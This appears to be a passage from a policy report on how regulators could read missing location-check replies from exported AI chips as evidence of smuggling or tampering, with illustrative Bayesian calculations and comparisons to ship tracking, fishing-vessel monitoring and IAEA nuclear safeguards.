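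| GPU replacement | Permanent for the old GPU | One chip | About 0.45% a year (measured, six cases) | Manufacturer's return record |
| Loss of outside connection | Hours to days (guess) | A whole site | Unknown | Provider's outage notice, firewall log |
| Missing or broken agent | Until someone notices (guess) | One server or a whole site | Unknown | Software log, valid reply after the repair |
| Switched-off servers and shelf spares | Weeks to months (guess) | A few servers or a whole site | Spares about 5%, including running ones (measured at one site) | Power records, inventory |
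| Resale | Weeks (guess) | A few servers or a whole site | Thousands of B300s in November 2026 (reported) | Sales contract, new owner's receipt |
| Retirement | Permanent | One chip or a whole site | Unknown | Scrap or destruction certificate |

Short silences are the best measured, but they matter least. If a landmark keeps trying for several days before it records a missed reply, most reboots and many repairs will never show up. The figures for silences that last for months are nearly all guesses, even though these silences probably account for far more chips. At the downtime measured for H100s in Illinois, a running fleet would need about 86 million GPUs to have as many out of service at once as are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong.

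The long silences before first use are also the hardest to interpret, because a GPU still in its crate has no known site or date of last reply, unlike one that has run in Johor for a year. If an honest neocloud and a shell company each take delivery in Malaysia and say they are waiting for power, a landmark receives no replies from either company's chips, even after the shell company has sent its servers on to China.

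Paperwork may not distinguish a diverted chip from one that has never been switched on at its declared site. A warehouse receipt shows that crates arrived but not that they stayed, and carrier tracking locates a box without confirming what is inside. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers can forge documents, and they expect document checks alone to work only against people of low to moderate sophistication. The alternative is to open the crate and, preferably, power up the chip and have it sign a challenge.

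## How strong is a missing signal as evidence of diversion or tampering?

A missing reply is weak evidence of diversion by itself, because chips that haven't been diverted often go silent too. In an illustrative fleet where 1% of chips are diverted and all of those are silent, along with 5% of the others, about one silent chip in six is diverted. The evidence is stronger if the silence outlasts ordinary outages or follows a pattern that a power cut or warehouse storage wouldn't explain. But silence alone can't show whether someone moved a chip or tampered with it in place.

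### When should a reply have come?

On October 1, 2026, authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers, some with A100 and H100 GPUs, went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), which proposes building a 5G radio into the GPU's package, notes that the chips "reported nothing" and that investigators pieced together this and similar cases from shipping and payment records, months or years later.

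But no landmark was checking on those chips, so they would have sent no signal from a legitimate data center either. The missing signal was therefore not evidence of diversion or tampering.

Failing to find something is strong evidence that it isn't there only if the search would very probably have found it. Philosophers of science who have used probability theory to analyze the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" conclude that it is false as a general rule, though often close to true. Dugald Bell, the nineteenth-century geologist to whom a colleague attributed the saying, himself argued that the sea had never covered a certain area, because it would have left traces in countless places and hardly any had turned up.

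The strength of a missing signal as evidence depends on how likely the chip would have been to reply if it were at its declared site. A GPU in Johor that has replied every day for a year would very probably reply today, so its silence is some evidence of diversion or tampering. A GPU delivered last week may still be in its crate, and one in an air-gapped building can't reply. A 2024 IAPS study lists both chips that have never reported and chips that have stopped reporting as suspicious, but the two cases deserve different weight.

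For a missing signal to be evidence of diversion, diverted chips must also be less likely to reply than other chips, but that isn't always true. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a hypothetical GPU in Singapore that serves a group with ties to China. That GPU hasn't moved, so a search for silent chips would miss it.

### Bayes' rule and a fleet of 100,000 chips

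Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest with odds. A 1% chance that a chip is diverted means odds of 1 to 99. Then:

odds after the silence = odds before the silence × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of silence if diverted ÷ chance of silence if not diverted

Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 chips, of which 1% have been diverted, and that at any moment 95% of the diverted chips and 5% of the others are silent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real fleet.

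| | Silent | Replying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Not diverted | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 5, or 19. The odds of diversion rise from 1:99 to 19:99, or a probability of about 16%. Counting chips gives the same answer, because 950 of the 5,900 silent chips are diverted.

The chance that a silent chip has been diverted is much lower than 95%. Chips that haven't been diverted outnumber diverted ones by 99 to 1, so even a small share of them going silent accounts for most of the silent chips. An official who accused the owner of every silent chip would be wrong about five times in six.

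The list is still quite a good guide to where to look. An inspector picking from the silent chips would find that one in six had been diverted, compared with one in a hundred if picking at random. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise gives location checks this modest role of generating leads for BIS to investigate.

The result depends mostly on how often honest chips are silent. If 20% of them are silent, the list grows to 20,750 chips, of which under 5% are diverted. If only 0.5% are silent, the list has 1,445 chips, of which about 66% are diverted. The share of diverted chips that are silent matters much less. Raising it from 95% to 100% would increase the probability that a silent chip is diverted only from 16% to 17%. Halving the share of honest chips that are silent to 2.5% would increase that probability to 28%.

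For a running data center with a good connection, 0.5% may be realistic, since measured downtime at the supercomputing center in Illinois was 0.6–0.7%. But 0.5% is much too low for a fleet that includes chips in warehouses or unfinished buildings.

### How common is diversion to begin with?

The 1% is the least certain number in the example, because nobody knows how much diversion has escaped notice. Epoch AI's plausible range for the share that investigators and journalists catch is 10% to 80%, so the implied total amount of diversion could vary by a factor of eight. If 5% of the chips in the example were diverted instead of 1%, a silent chip would have a 50% chance of being one of them.

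The table shows the probability that a silent chip is diverted for several combinations, with 95% of diverted chips silent in each case.

| Share of honest chips silent | 0.1% of chips diverted | 1% diverted | 10% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 16% | 66% | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | 16% | 68% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 35% |

A regulator can use different starting probabilities for different owners. It might use 0.1% for a large cloud company with a long record and 10% for a new firm with no website that ordered 2,000 GPUs. If 5% of chips that haven't been diverted fail to reply, a missing reply would then mean a 2% chance of diversion for the cloud company and 68% for the new firm. But if the regulator chose 10% partly because the new firm's chips had never replied, it can't raise the figure again for the same silence, because that would count the evidence twice.

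### How much does it help to wait?

Most outages end quickly, while a chip smuggled into China will usually stay silent, so waiting removes many legitimate chips from the list of silent ones. To estimate how fast this happens, we can split the 5% of legitimate chips that are silent into two groups. The first group, 3,960 chips (4 percentage points), is in outages that last 3 days on average. The other 990 chips (1 percentage point) are in storage for an average of 120 days.

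Assume that both kinds of silence follow an exponential distribution, so that a silence is equally likely to end on any given day, however long it has already lasted. Then:

share still silent after t days = e^(−t ÷ average length in days)

If the 950 diverted chips never reply, the list shrinks like this:

| Days since the start | Still in an outage | Still in storage | Diverted | Share diverted |
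|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,960 | 990 | 950 | 16% |
| 7 | 384 | 934 | 950 | 42% |
| 30 | Fewer than 1 | 771 | 950 | 55% |
| 90 | 0 | 468 | 950 | 67% |
| 180 | 0 | 221 | 950 | 81% |
| 365 | 0 | 47 | 950 | 95% |

A month of silence raises the probability of diversion from 16% to 55%, because nearly all outages end within that time. After that, the only silent chips that haven't been diverted are in storage, and the odds of diversion double only every 83 days. The probability reaches 90% after about nine months, and a smuggler could have been using the chips throughout.

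The innocent cause that lasts longest limits how much waiting can help. If storage lasted 30 days on average instead of 120, diverted chips would make up 95% of those still silent after 90 days, instead of 67%. Shorter outages would barely change that figure.

Some honest chips go silent permanently because they are replaced. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that data centers replace 0.45% of their GPUs a year, which would be about 446 of the 99,000 honest chips. If the owners didn't report these replacements, the dead GPUs would stay on the list forever. One year's worth would keep the diverted share of the list below about 68%, however long the regulator waited.

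The exponential assumption suits random faults better than storage. If chips are being stored until a data center in Johor opens in June, a missing signal is unremarkable in April but much more suspicious in August. Stored chips can also come back online all at once, as the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong might if Beijing approved the imports.

The shares in the table are for chips that were already silent on the first day, some of them for months. A chip that stopped replying exactly 30 days ago is weaker evidence of diversion. If 3,960 chips are in outages at any given time and outages average 3 days, 1,320 new outages start every day. About 8 more chips go into storage each day. If the 950 diverted chips built up evenly over two years, only 1.3 of them went silent each day. A silence that began today has about one chance in a thousand of being a diversion. If it lasts 30 days, the chance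 rises to about 17%, and after 90 days to about 25%. An alarm for every new silence would produce more than 1,300 alerts a day, nearly all false.

### Two thousand silent chips at one site

Suppose 2,000 chips in one building go silent together. Multiplying the likelihood ratio of 19 by itself for each chip would overstate the evidence of diversion, because their silence may share one cause. Two silent chips would give a 78% chance of diversion and three would give nearly 99%, so any server that lost power would look like proof of smuggling.

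Multiplying is valid only if the chips' silences are independent, meaning that one honest chip's silence doesn't make another's more likely. Silences in a shared building aren't independent, because one cut cable or deleted firewall rule silences all 2,000 chips. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often an honest site goes completely silent. Assume that the owner diverted either all the chips or none. If 5% of honest sites are completely silent at any moment, the likelihood ratio for the whole site is still 19, and the probability is still 16%. If 1% are silent, the ratio is 95 and the probability is about 49%. Both figures are far below what multiplying would give.

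The size of the group still affects which cases to inspect first. A 16% chance that someone diverted 2,000 chips deserves inspection before a 16% chance that someone diverted one.

Repeated misses by a single chip raise the same problem. Rajaraman and colleagues set their time limit so that an honest chip misses it about once in 1,000 rounds, and they flag a chip only if it misses 9 or more of its last 1,000. If the misses are independent, an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged in any such window. But a single restart that lasts nine rounds would be enough to flag it. In their simulation the misses didn't cluster, and no honest chip had more than 4. However, they simulated only 20 chips, each alone on its own cell, and they say that 20 runs can't establish a real false-alarm rate.

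They also tested how their radio would work with an earlier design's harsher rule, which permanently disables a chip after one failed check. The rule would have shut down 11 of the 20 honest chips within 1,000 rounds. That is about what chance predicts, since a chip with a one-in-1,000 failure rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tries.

Dependence also makes it harder to measure how often honest chips go silent. Survey statisticians use this formula for n members of a group that tend to behave alike:

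effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.1, 2,000 chips at one site provide about as much information as 10 independent chips. A trial with 40 chips at each of 50 sites would therefore be far more useful than one with 2,000 chips in a single building.

### Which patterns point to diversion?

What silent chips have in common can suggest a cause. If they share a building, the network or power supply is the likely cause. If they are in many buildings but use the same landmark, the landmark may have failed or someone may be flooding it with traffic. According to IAPS, most such attacks last only hours. If they all run the same version of the host agent, an update may have broken it.

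Missing signals are more worrying when the silent chips share a reseller. If 1,000 silent chips are spread over 20 buildings and have only their reseller in common, a cable or power cut doesn't explain the pattern. The reseller may have set up the agent badly at all 20 sites, but a few phone calls should be enough to check.

Some of the shipments Kondi found only passed through Malaysia. Chips diverted this way never run there, so they never send a first reply. Suppose that three months after delivery, 98% of diverted chips have yet to reply, as have 30% of honest ones because many honest buyers are still waiting for power. The likelihood ratio is then only 3.3, which raises a 1% starting probability of diversion to 3%. But diversion often happens at this stage, so a higher starting probability may be fair, and 10% would rise to 27%. A chip that has never replied can therefore deserve more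 attention than one that stopped replying after a year, even though its silence is weaker evidence.

**Partial silence in a rack.** If three of a server's eight GPUs stop replying while the other five carry on, the building has power and a connection, and the host agent is running. This rules out the most common innocent explanations. The alleged Super Micro scheme moved whole servers, but some smugglers ship only a handful of GPUs, so someone may have removed these three to sell. A single fault may also have cut them off from the server. Three separate breakdowns at the same time would be very unlikely at a replacement rate of 0.45% a year. The operator should have a repair record, and anyone who opens the server can see whether the GPUs are there.

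A lawfully resold chip also goes silent, so the useful evidence is whether it starts reporting again at the buyer's declared site. If honest buyers take three weeks on average to reinstall a chip, again with an exponential distribution, about 37% of their chips will still be silent after three weeks but only 1.4% after 90 days. If 95% of diverted chips are silent, the likelihood ratio is 2.6 after three weeks and 69 after 90 days. Ninety days of silence would be much weaker evidence if the buyer's data center weren't finished.

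### Innocent, tampered with or diverted?

A third possibility is that the chip is at its declared site but someone there is interfering with it. The owner might block its reports to hide who is using it, alter its firmware, or try to extract its secret key. The table compares how well each explanation fits five things a regulator might observe.

| Observation | Innocent | Tampered with in place | Diverted | What it supports |
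|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | Common during outages and storage | Expected if someone blocks the reports | Expected if the chip is switched off or cut off | Either kind of wrongdoing, more so as time passes |
| Late reply | Common on slow or indirect connections | Possible if added software or a proxy slows it down | Expected if someone relays the signature from far away | Very little, unless honest chips are almost never late |
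| Failed attestation | Possible after a firmware update or a certificate problem | Expected if someone altered the firmware | Possible if the new owner altered it | Tampering, especially if the reply is fast |
| Reply from an unexpected region | Possible after a lawful resale or a change of network | Possible if someone copied the key | Expected if the new owner connects the chip | Diversion, if timing confirms the region |
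| Return after a gap | Expected after an outage or storage | Possible if someone opened the server during the gap | Unlikely, unless someone copied the key or brought the chip back | Mostly an innocent cause |

IAPS divides attacks on location checks into blocking the report and faking it. If the report is blocked, a landmark in Singapore gets no reply, whether the GPU is in Johor or Shenzhen. Suppose that 500 of the 100,000 chips have been tampered with in place and 1,000 diverted, and that 95% of both groups are silent, along with 5% of the rest. Among the silent chips, 475 have been tampered with, 950 have been diverted and the other 4,925 are unaffected. For a silent chip, the probability of diversion rises from 1% to 15% and that of tampering from 0.5% to 7.5%, but diversion is still twice as likely as tampering because both groups are equally likely to be silent. Waiting doesn't help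 if both stay silent. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the chip. For example, if the building's electricity use hasn't fallen, the GPUs are probably still running there.

A missing signal is also more likely to expose some offenders than others. A shell company that plans to disappear can simply block the reports, while a company that wants to keep buying chips has more reason to fake them.

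**Late reply.** A late reply can make diversion less likely than it was before the check. In the worked example, only 50 diverted chips reply. Suppose all 50 reply late because someone relays their signatures from China. IAPS thought that perhaps more than half of honest replies would fail the strictest distance limit. If half do, 47,075 chips reply late and only 0.1% of them are diverted, compared with 1% of the whole fleet. If 5% of honest replies are late, about 1% of the late chips are diverted, so a late reply is practically worthless as evidence. If only 0.1% of honest replies are late, 35% of the late chips are diverted.

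Rajaraman and colleagues aim for that last figure with a fast, dedicated 5G cell at each site. In their simulation, every reply relayed over 300 km or more of fiber missed the time limit. An ordinary 5G cell did much worse because it let the chip send only once every 10 ms, so the relay delay often overlapped with time the reply would have spent waiting anyway. Even with a 1,000 km relay, only 0.4% of replies were late, compared with 0.1% without a relay, so a single late reply on that network would have a likelihood ratio of only 4.

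The meaning of a **failed attestation** depends on which check failed. If a valid signature arrives within 3 ms but the firmware measurement is wrong, the chip's key is near the landmark, and the likely explanations are tampering in place or an update that the manufacturer hasn't yet added to its list of approved versions. If the signature is invalid, the reply shows only that something nearby answered, which could be a faulty GPU or a replica. When many GPUs fail on the day of an update, the cause is probably innocent, but a single failure among thousands of identical machines is harder to explain.

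**Reply from an unexpected region.** Suppose a GPU declared in Frankfurt replies to the Singapore landmark in 3 ms. Its key is within 450 km of Singapore, whatever the register shows. This is the strongest of the five observations, because a slow network or power cut can't produce it. The owner may have sold the chip lawfully without updating the register, or someone may have copied the key. Either way, the chip's declared location needs correcting or explaining. An unexpected internet address is much weaker evidence, since it may only reflect a proxy or a database error. IAPS suggests tracing the messages' route, comparing it with databases of network addresses and asking the internet provider.

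A chip in China is unlikely to be identified so clearly. Unless a landmark is nearby, its reply will only be late, so this observation is more useful for detecting unauthorized moves between countries that have landmarks.

If a GPU in Johor is silent for 40 days and then replies in 3 ms with a valid attestation, it was most likely switched off. But the reply doesn't show what happened during the gap, and 40 days is long enough to open a server and try to extract the GPU's key. If that succeeded, the reply may come from another device. A returning GPU deserves a closer look if the gap was much longer than the repair the owner reported, or if its reply times differ from those before the gap.

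Returns are also the best source of data on how long innocent silences last. After a year or two, a regulator could use them to replace the illustrative averages of 3 and 120 days with measured ones. It would have to account for innocent chips that were still silent, because leaving them out would make storage periods look shorter than they are and long silences look more suspicious than they are.

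## How do ship tracking and nuclear safeguards treat lost signals?

Authorities that monitor ships and nuclear material generally treat a lost signal as a reason to check, and they can check without it. Researchers can identify ships that deliberately stopped transmitting, but only where reception is good and the ship had been transmitting normally. Fishing regulators require the crew of a boat that stops transmitting to report by other means, and nuclear inspectors can measure the material again. Chip monitoring could use much of this approach, but a missing chip is harder to find than a ship and can go without power for months.

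### Switched off or badly received?

Many ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). Its purpose is to prevent collisions, but satellites also pick up the signals, so anyone with the data can follow ships around the world. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons for gaps in this record. Too many ships may be transmitting in one place, equipment on the ship or at the receiver may work badly, or the crew may have switched the transponder off.

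Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to identify when fishing vessels had deliberately switched off AIS. They collected 28 billion AIS messages from 2017 to 2019, including 3.7 billion from fishing vessels, and set aside the gaps that ordinary faults could easily explain. They excluded waters within 50 nautical miles (93 km) of shore, where signals interfere with one another and tracking passes from coastal receivers to satellites. They also excluded areas where satellites usually received 10 or fewer positions per vessel per day, and gaps of under 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies too much over shorter periods.

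A simple rule then classified each remaining gap as a suspected switch-off only if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before the gap. A flagged ship had therefore been transmitting well, in a place with good reception, before it disappeared for at least half a day. A GPU in Johor that had answered every challenge for a year and then stopped would be a similar case.

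The rule flagged 55,368 gaps, and more than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one. The gaps hid up to 6% of fishing vessel activity, or more than 4.9 million hours. Leaving out gaps longer than two weeks lowers the share to 3.2%, so these longer gaps account for about half of the hidden time. The hidden share ranged from up to 5% for trawlers to up to 21% for tuna purse seiners, which catch whole schools of fish in a large net.

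Welch and colleagues tested the rule on labeled gaps from exactEarth, a satellite company that hadn't supplied their main data. The rule wrongly flagged 3.72% of the gaps that weren't deliberate, and 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate. They had chosen it to keep false accusations low, even if that meant missing real cases. It scored 0.739 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes false alarms more than misses, which implies that it caught only about half of the deliberate switch-offs.

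The 86% also depends on the share of gaps in the test that were deliberate, which seems to have been about a third. If that share had been only 1%, the same error rates would mean that only about 11% of the flagged gaps were deliberate. Similarly, a chip's silence is weaker evidence of diversion when few chips are diverted.

### Why crews switch off

Even if a crew did switch off the transponder, that doesn't show they were fishing illegally, because not every ship has to carry AIS or keep it on. To find likely motives, Welch and colleagues compared where ships went silent with where they fished.

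Many switch-offs were near refrigerated cargo ships, which collect catch at sea and can help bring illegal fish to market. Others were about 200 nautical miles from shore, where a country's exclusive fishing waters usually end. Over 96% of the switch-offs next to exclusive fishing waters were beside a foreign country's waters. One vessel, the *Oyang 77*, switched off its AIS nine times beside Argentina's waters before the Argentine coast guard caught it and authorities charged it with fishing there illegally.

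But trawlers tended to go silent over rich fishing grounds, probably to hide the grounds from competitors, and tuna boats did so in areas with many pirate attacks. US trawlers off Alaska also often switched off AIS while still reporting to the government through a separate system. One crew switched off their vessel's AIS but left a transmitter running on the fishing gear. Its signal revealed that the vessel met a cargo ship to transfer its catch, which both vessels were authorized to do.

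*Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (2024) attributes most of the fishing activity missing from AIS there to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage, and only 11–16% to deliberate switch-offs. This is compatible with the earlier figure of up to 6%, which is a share of all fishing activity, including what AIS recorded.

Sanctions officials are similarly cautious. In 2020 guidance for the shipping industry, the US Treasury, State Department and Coast Guard listed switching off AIS as a common way to hide illicit trade, but accepted that safety concerns and poor transmission can also cause gaps in the signal.

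### When a fishing boat's tracker fails

Fishing authorities supplement AIS with vessel monitoring systems, which require many boats to carry a separate tracker that reports to the government. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2196* (2025) requires trackers to report at least every two hours, or every 30 minutes in and near restricted fishing areas. From July 10, 2027, the general interval will also be 30 minutes, although countries may allow an hour for boats fishing farther out. If the connection fails, the tracker must store its positions and send them later, so the gap need not be permanent.

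Since January 10, 2026, a companion law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), has set the rules for what happens when a boat's tracker fails. The captain must send the boat's position by other means at least every four hours. A captain who misses these reports must send the position immediately or return to port. A boat with a broken tracker may not leave port until the authorities confirm that the tracker works again. The authorities can make exceptions for a trip to repair or replace the tracker and, occasionally, when the repair is delayed.

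If the monitoring center receives nothing from a boat for 12 hours, or six reports in a row at the current two-hour interval, it must contact the captain or operator. If a boat goes silent for that long more than three times in a calendar year, the authorities must have its tracker thoroughly checked and investigate whether someone has tampered with it.

Other regulators follow similar steps. American rules in the eCFR's *Requirements for Enhanced Mobile Transceiver Units (EMTUs)* require hourly reports from boats with high-seas fishing permits. WCPFC's *CMM 2011-02 9a VMS SSPs 5.4* describes the procedure of the commission that manages fishing in the western and central Pacific.

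| | European Union | United States, high-seas permits | Western and central Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the procedure | A known fault, or a notice after 12 hours without data | A known fault, or a notice from officials | Two missed positions in a row, if officials can't restore contact |
| Reports during the failure | At least every 4 hours | As officials instruct | Every 6 hours |
| Limit on sailing | No leaving port until the tracker works, with exceptions | Repair within 30 days or before leaving port, whichever is sooner | Stop fishing and return to port after 30 days |

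Crews can also switch off a tracker lawfully if they give notice. An American boat may do so if it will stay docked for more than 72 hours, or if it will go more than 30 days without operating on the high seas or in any fishery that requires the tracker. The owner must first report where the boat is and why the tracker will be off. Before the boat goes out again, officials must confirm that they are receiving its position. In Britain, according to the government guidance *VMS reports*, the tracker sends a message when the vessel powers down and another when power returns, which helps officials distinguish a shutdown from a lost connection.

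In the EU, a tracker's first position after it is switched back on must generally be within 500 meters of its last position before it was switched off. Matching positions don't prove that the boat stayed in port, but a captain who sailed with the tracker off would be breaking the rules for the whole trip, and a patrol could spot the boat. These rules make a missing signal easier to act on, because officials don't have to prove why a tracker stopped before they penalize the captain for failing to report.

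### Continuity of knowledge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors count and measure the material, then leave cameras and seals to show whether anyone moves it while they are away. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge," and having it reduces the need to remeasure the material at every visit.

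A seal shows whether someone has opened a container. Passive seals have no electronics and carry a unique number and pattern of markings, while active seals have a battery and record every opening and closing. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms, inspectors must also examine the container and how the seal is attached. Someone could cut through the back of the box and leave the seal intact. Monitoring equipment can also send regular data on its own condition, which helps the agency notice a fault or tampering early.

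If someone breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency, the IAEA must normally be notified by the fastest means available. The agency doesn't conclude that material is missing just because a camera or seal has failed. If doubts remain, inspectors verify the material itself. However, tampering with the equipment or refusing inspectors access can itself count as an anomaly.

To verify the material, inspectors can measure the gamma rays and neutrons that uranium and plutonium give off. Used fuel in a cooling pond also produces a blue glow, which lets inspectors distinguish it from dummies. They can measure a random sample instead of every item, using this formula for its size:

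n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the smallest number a thief would have to tamper with to get the amount of concern, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft. Suppose there are 100 containers and a thief would have to empty at least 5. To keep the chance of missing the theft at 5%, inspectors would have to measure 46 of the containers, assuming they recognize an empty one when they measure it.

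### Lost data in Ukraine and Iran

Russian forces occupied the Chornobyl nuclear site in Ukraine from February 24 to March 31, 2022, and the IAEA received no remote data from it for two months. According to the IAEA's *Update 74* (2022), inspectors and technicians who then visited the site recovered the data from all the unattended monitoring systems and used satellite links to restore transmission from all but one facility. The systems had kept their records while transmission was down.

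The IAEA lost its connection to Zaporizhzhya, Ukraine's largest nuclear plant, on May 30, 2022, and regained it almost two weeks later. It then downloaded the stored camera images to check whether continuity of knowledge had survived. But its head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors still had to visit, because the time between physical checks can't exceed a set limit and workers had recently refueled two reactors. The connection failed again on June 25, which the IAEA blamed on a disruption of the plant's communication systems.

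An apparent attack in June 2021 damaged the IAEA's cameras at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, Iran. When inspectors saw the cameras in September, one was in pieces and its recording unit and data storage were missing, as BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. Grossi wrote that the agency was "not in a position to recover continuity of knowledge" about the activities the cameras had recorded. In December, Iran agreed to let the agency install new cameras but still hadn't produced the footage. Grossi doubted that it was missing, according to Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished*.

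Karaj is the closest parallel to AI chips because uranium centrifuges are manufactured machines rather than nuclear material. Inspectors can count the centrifuges they find, but without a reliable production record, they can't work out how many left the site while the cameras weren't recording. Chips are easier to account for because the manufacturer knows how many it made and each chip has its own key.

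### What would work for chips?

Welch and colleagues could interpret a gap in a ship's signals because they knew how well satellites normally received signals in that area. A chip regulator could measure the usual reply rate at each data center and give less weight to missing replies from sites with unreliable connections. But the researchers' rule excludes any ship that wasn't transmitting well just before the gap. An equivalent rule for chips would exclude every GPU that had never replied, including those that smugglers divert before anyone installs them.

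A regulator that watches only known sites can also miss what is at other sites. Avellar and Grunewald say that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began using a broader range of information about each country. A chip regulator would likewise need trade records and tips to find unregistered GPUs.

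Some proposals would require chip owners to explain gaps in reporting, and the fishing rules are a useful model for this. An honest operator could easily give notice before a planned shutdown. Enforcement would be harder than with boats, because a data center can keep running its GPUs after they stop reporting. A fishing boat has to return to port, where officials can stop it from leaving until its tracker works. A 30-day repair limit also makes little sense for chips that can't be installed for months because their building isn't ready.

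The recovered data from Chornobyl has no good equivalent for chips. A GPU without power records nothing, and a signed log from a running GPU doesn't show where it was. Passive seals seem more promising because they need no power. An inspector could have a GPU sign a challenge, seal the GPU in a crate, and on later visits check the seal instead of powering up the GPU. Someone could still ship the sealed crate to China, so the inspector could also use a seal to attach the crate to the warehouse, as the IAEA does when it attaches containers to immovable objects.

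For chips, the independent search is the hardest part to replace. Radar satellites can detect a ship that isn't transmitting, and the vessels with gaps in the northeast Pacific study averaged 34 meters long. A GPU can fit in a backpack, and no satellite can see it inside a building. If the GPU is where its owner says it is, an inspector can test it there or the owner can mail it in. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a mailing deadline of 24 to 48 hours, to show that the chip was already in the country. These checks can clear an honest owner, but they don't show where a missing GPU went.

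## Can rules make silence more telling?

Rules can make silence stronger evidence of diversion if they give honest owners a reason to report and another way to prove where their chips are when the chips can't reply. Penalties alone achieve only part of this, because a chip in a crate can't answer a landmark, however large the fine. The Chip Security Act, which congressional negotiators have put into the annual defense bill, would leave most of these choices to the Commerce Department. None of its four main drafts from May 2025 to June 2026 defines what a missing reply means.

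### Why silence can give an owner away

An owner who loses nothing when a chip goes silent may leave a broken host agent unrepaired for months. If the owner could lose its next shipment over the silence, it will probably fix the agent within days. Owners whose chips still don't report then look more suspicious, because fewer honest owners have silent chips.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the general argument in 1981. Suppose five sellers have goods worth $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. Each can prove the value for free, and nobody can fake a proof. Buyers would pay a silent seller the average, $3, so the sellers of the $4 and $5 goods show their proof. Buyers now know that the remaining goods are worth $2 on average, so the $3 seller shows proof too, and then the $2 seller does the same. Only the $1 seller stays silent, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's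 goods are worth $1.

The argument assumes that everyone could report if they wanted to. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that it fails when some people have nothing to report and can't prove that. He was writing about company managers, who don't always have news for investors. A manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

A simple version of the model shows how much cover this gives. Goods are worth anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a share p of sellers can't prove what theirs are worth. The other sellers stay silent if the value is below this threshold:

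threshold = √p ÷ (1 + √p)

A seller at the threshold earns the same by proving the value of the goods as by selling them unproven. If p is zero, the threshold is also zero and everyone reports. If 1% of sellers can't report, the threshold is 0.09, so the worst 9% of those who could report stay silent. Buyers can't tell them from the much smaller number of sellers who have a real excuse.

For chips, the people with a real excuse are owners of air-gapped sites and of chips without power. Take 1,000 exported chips, 10 of them diverted and silent:

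| Honest chips that don't report | Silent chips in total | Share of silent chips that are diverted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% |
| 30 air-gapped and 70 unpowered | 110 | 9% |
| The same 100, plus 100 whose owners haven't bothered | 210 | 5% |

A penalty for silence can get owners who haven't bothered to report to do so, which raises the diverted share of silent chips from 5% to 9%. To raise it further, the regulator has to offer the other owners another way to prove where their chips are, such as a portable landmark for air-gapped sites and seals for crates. In this example, that would raise the share far more than the penalty would.

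### Registration and deadlines

Registration at delivery would require the buyer to tell BIS which chips have arrived, where they will run and when they should start. BIS would then know when to expect each chip's first reply. In the earlier example, 98% of diverted chips and 30% of honest ones had yet to reply three months after delivery, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.3. If honest buyers registered later start dates for two-thirds of their late chips, only 10% of honest chips would be overdue. The ratio would rise to 9.8, and a missing reply would raise a 10% starting probability of diversion to 52% instead of 27%.

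That improvement disappears if smugglers register late start dates as well. A shell company could also install its servers in Malaysia for a week, collect a first reply from each chip and ship them on. But it would have to pay for space, power and installation, so registration at least makes diversion slower and more expensive. The main burden on honest companies is that every reseller has to pass on serial numbers and customers' names, which many would prefer to keep from their suppliers.

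After registration, a reporting deadline sets how long a chip may stay silent before the owner has to act. The table applies four deadlines to the earlier fleet of 100,000 chips, with the same rates of outages, storage and diversion.

| Deadline | Honest chips that miss it each day | Share of missed deadlines that are diversions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 136 | 1% |
| 14 days | 20 | 6% |
| 30 days | 6 | 17% |
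| 90 days | 4 | 25% |

Extending the deadline from 7 days to 30 removes about 95% of the false alarms, but waiting another two months removes few more, so a deadline of about a month suits this fleet. It puts little burden on honest owners, who would repair most faults by then anyway, but it also gives a smuggler a month to move the chips and close the company. BIS could call sooner if 2,000 chips went silent together.

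### Declared offline, or explained afterward

An owner could also give notice before taking chips offline, stating where they are, why they will be off and when they should be back online. Operators of American fishing boats can already switch off their trackers in port on similar terms. Such notices would explain silences caused by planned shutdowns and storage, but owners could not give notice of an unexpected power cut.

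How much this helps depends on whether smugglers make the same declaration. Thirty days into the earlier example, the silent chips are 950 diverted ones and 771 honest ones in storage. Suppose honest owners have declared 90% of theirs:

| Share of diverted chips falsely declared offline | Diverted share of undeclared silent chips | Diverted share of declared chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0% |
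| Half | 86% | 41% |
| All | 0% | 58% |

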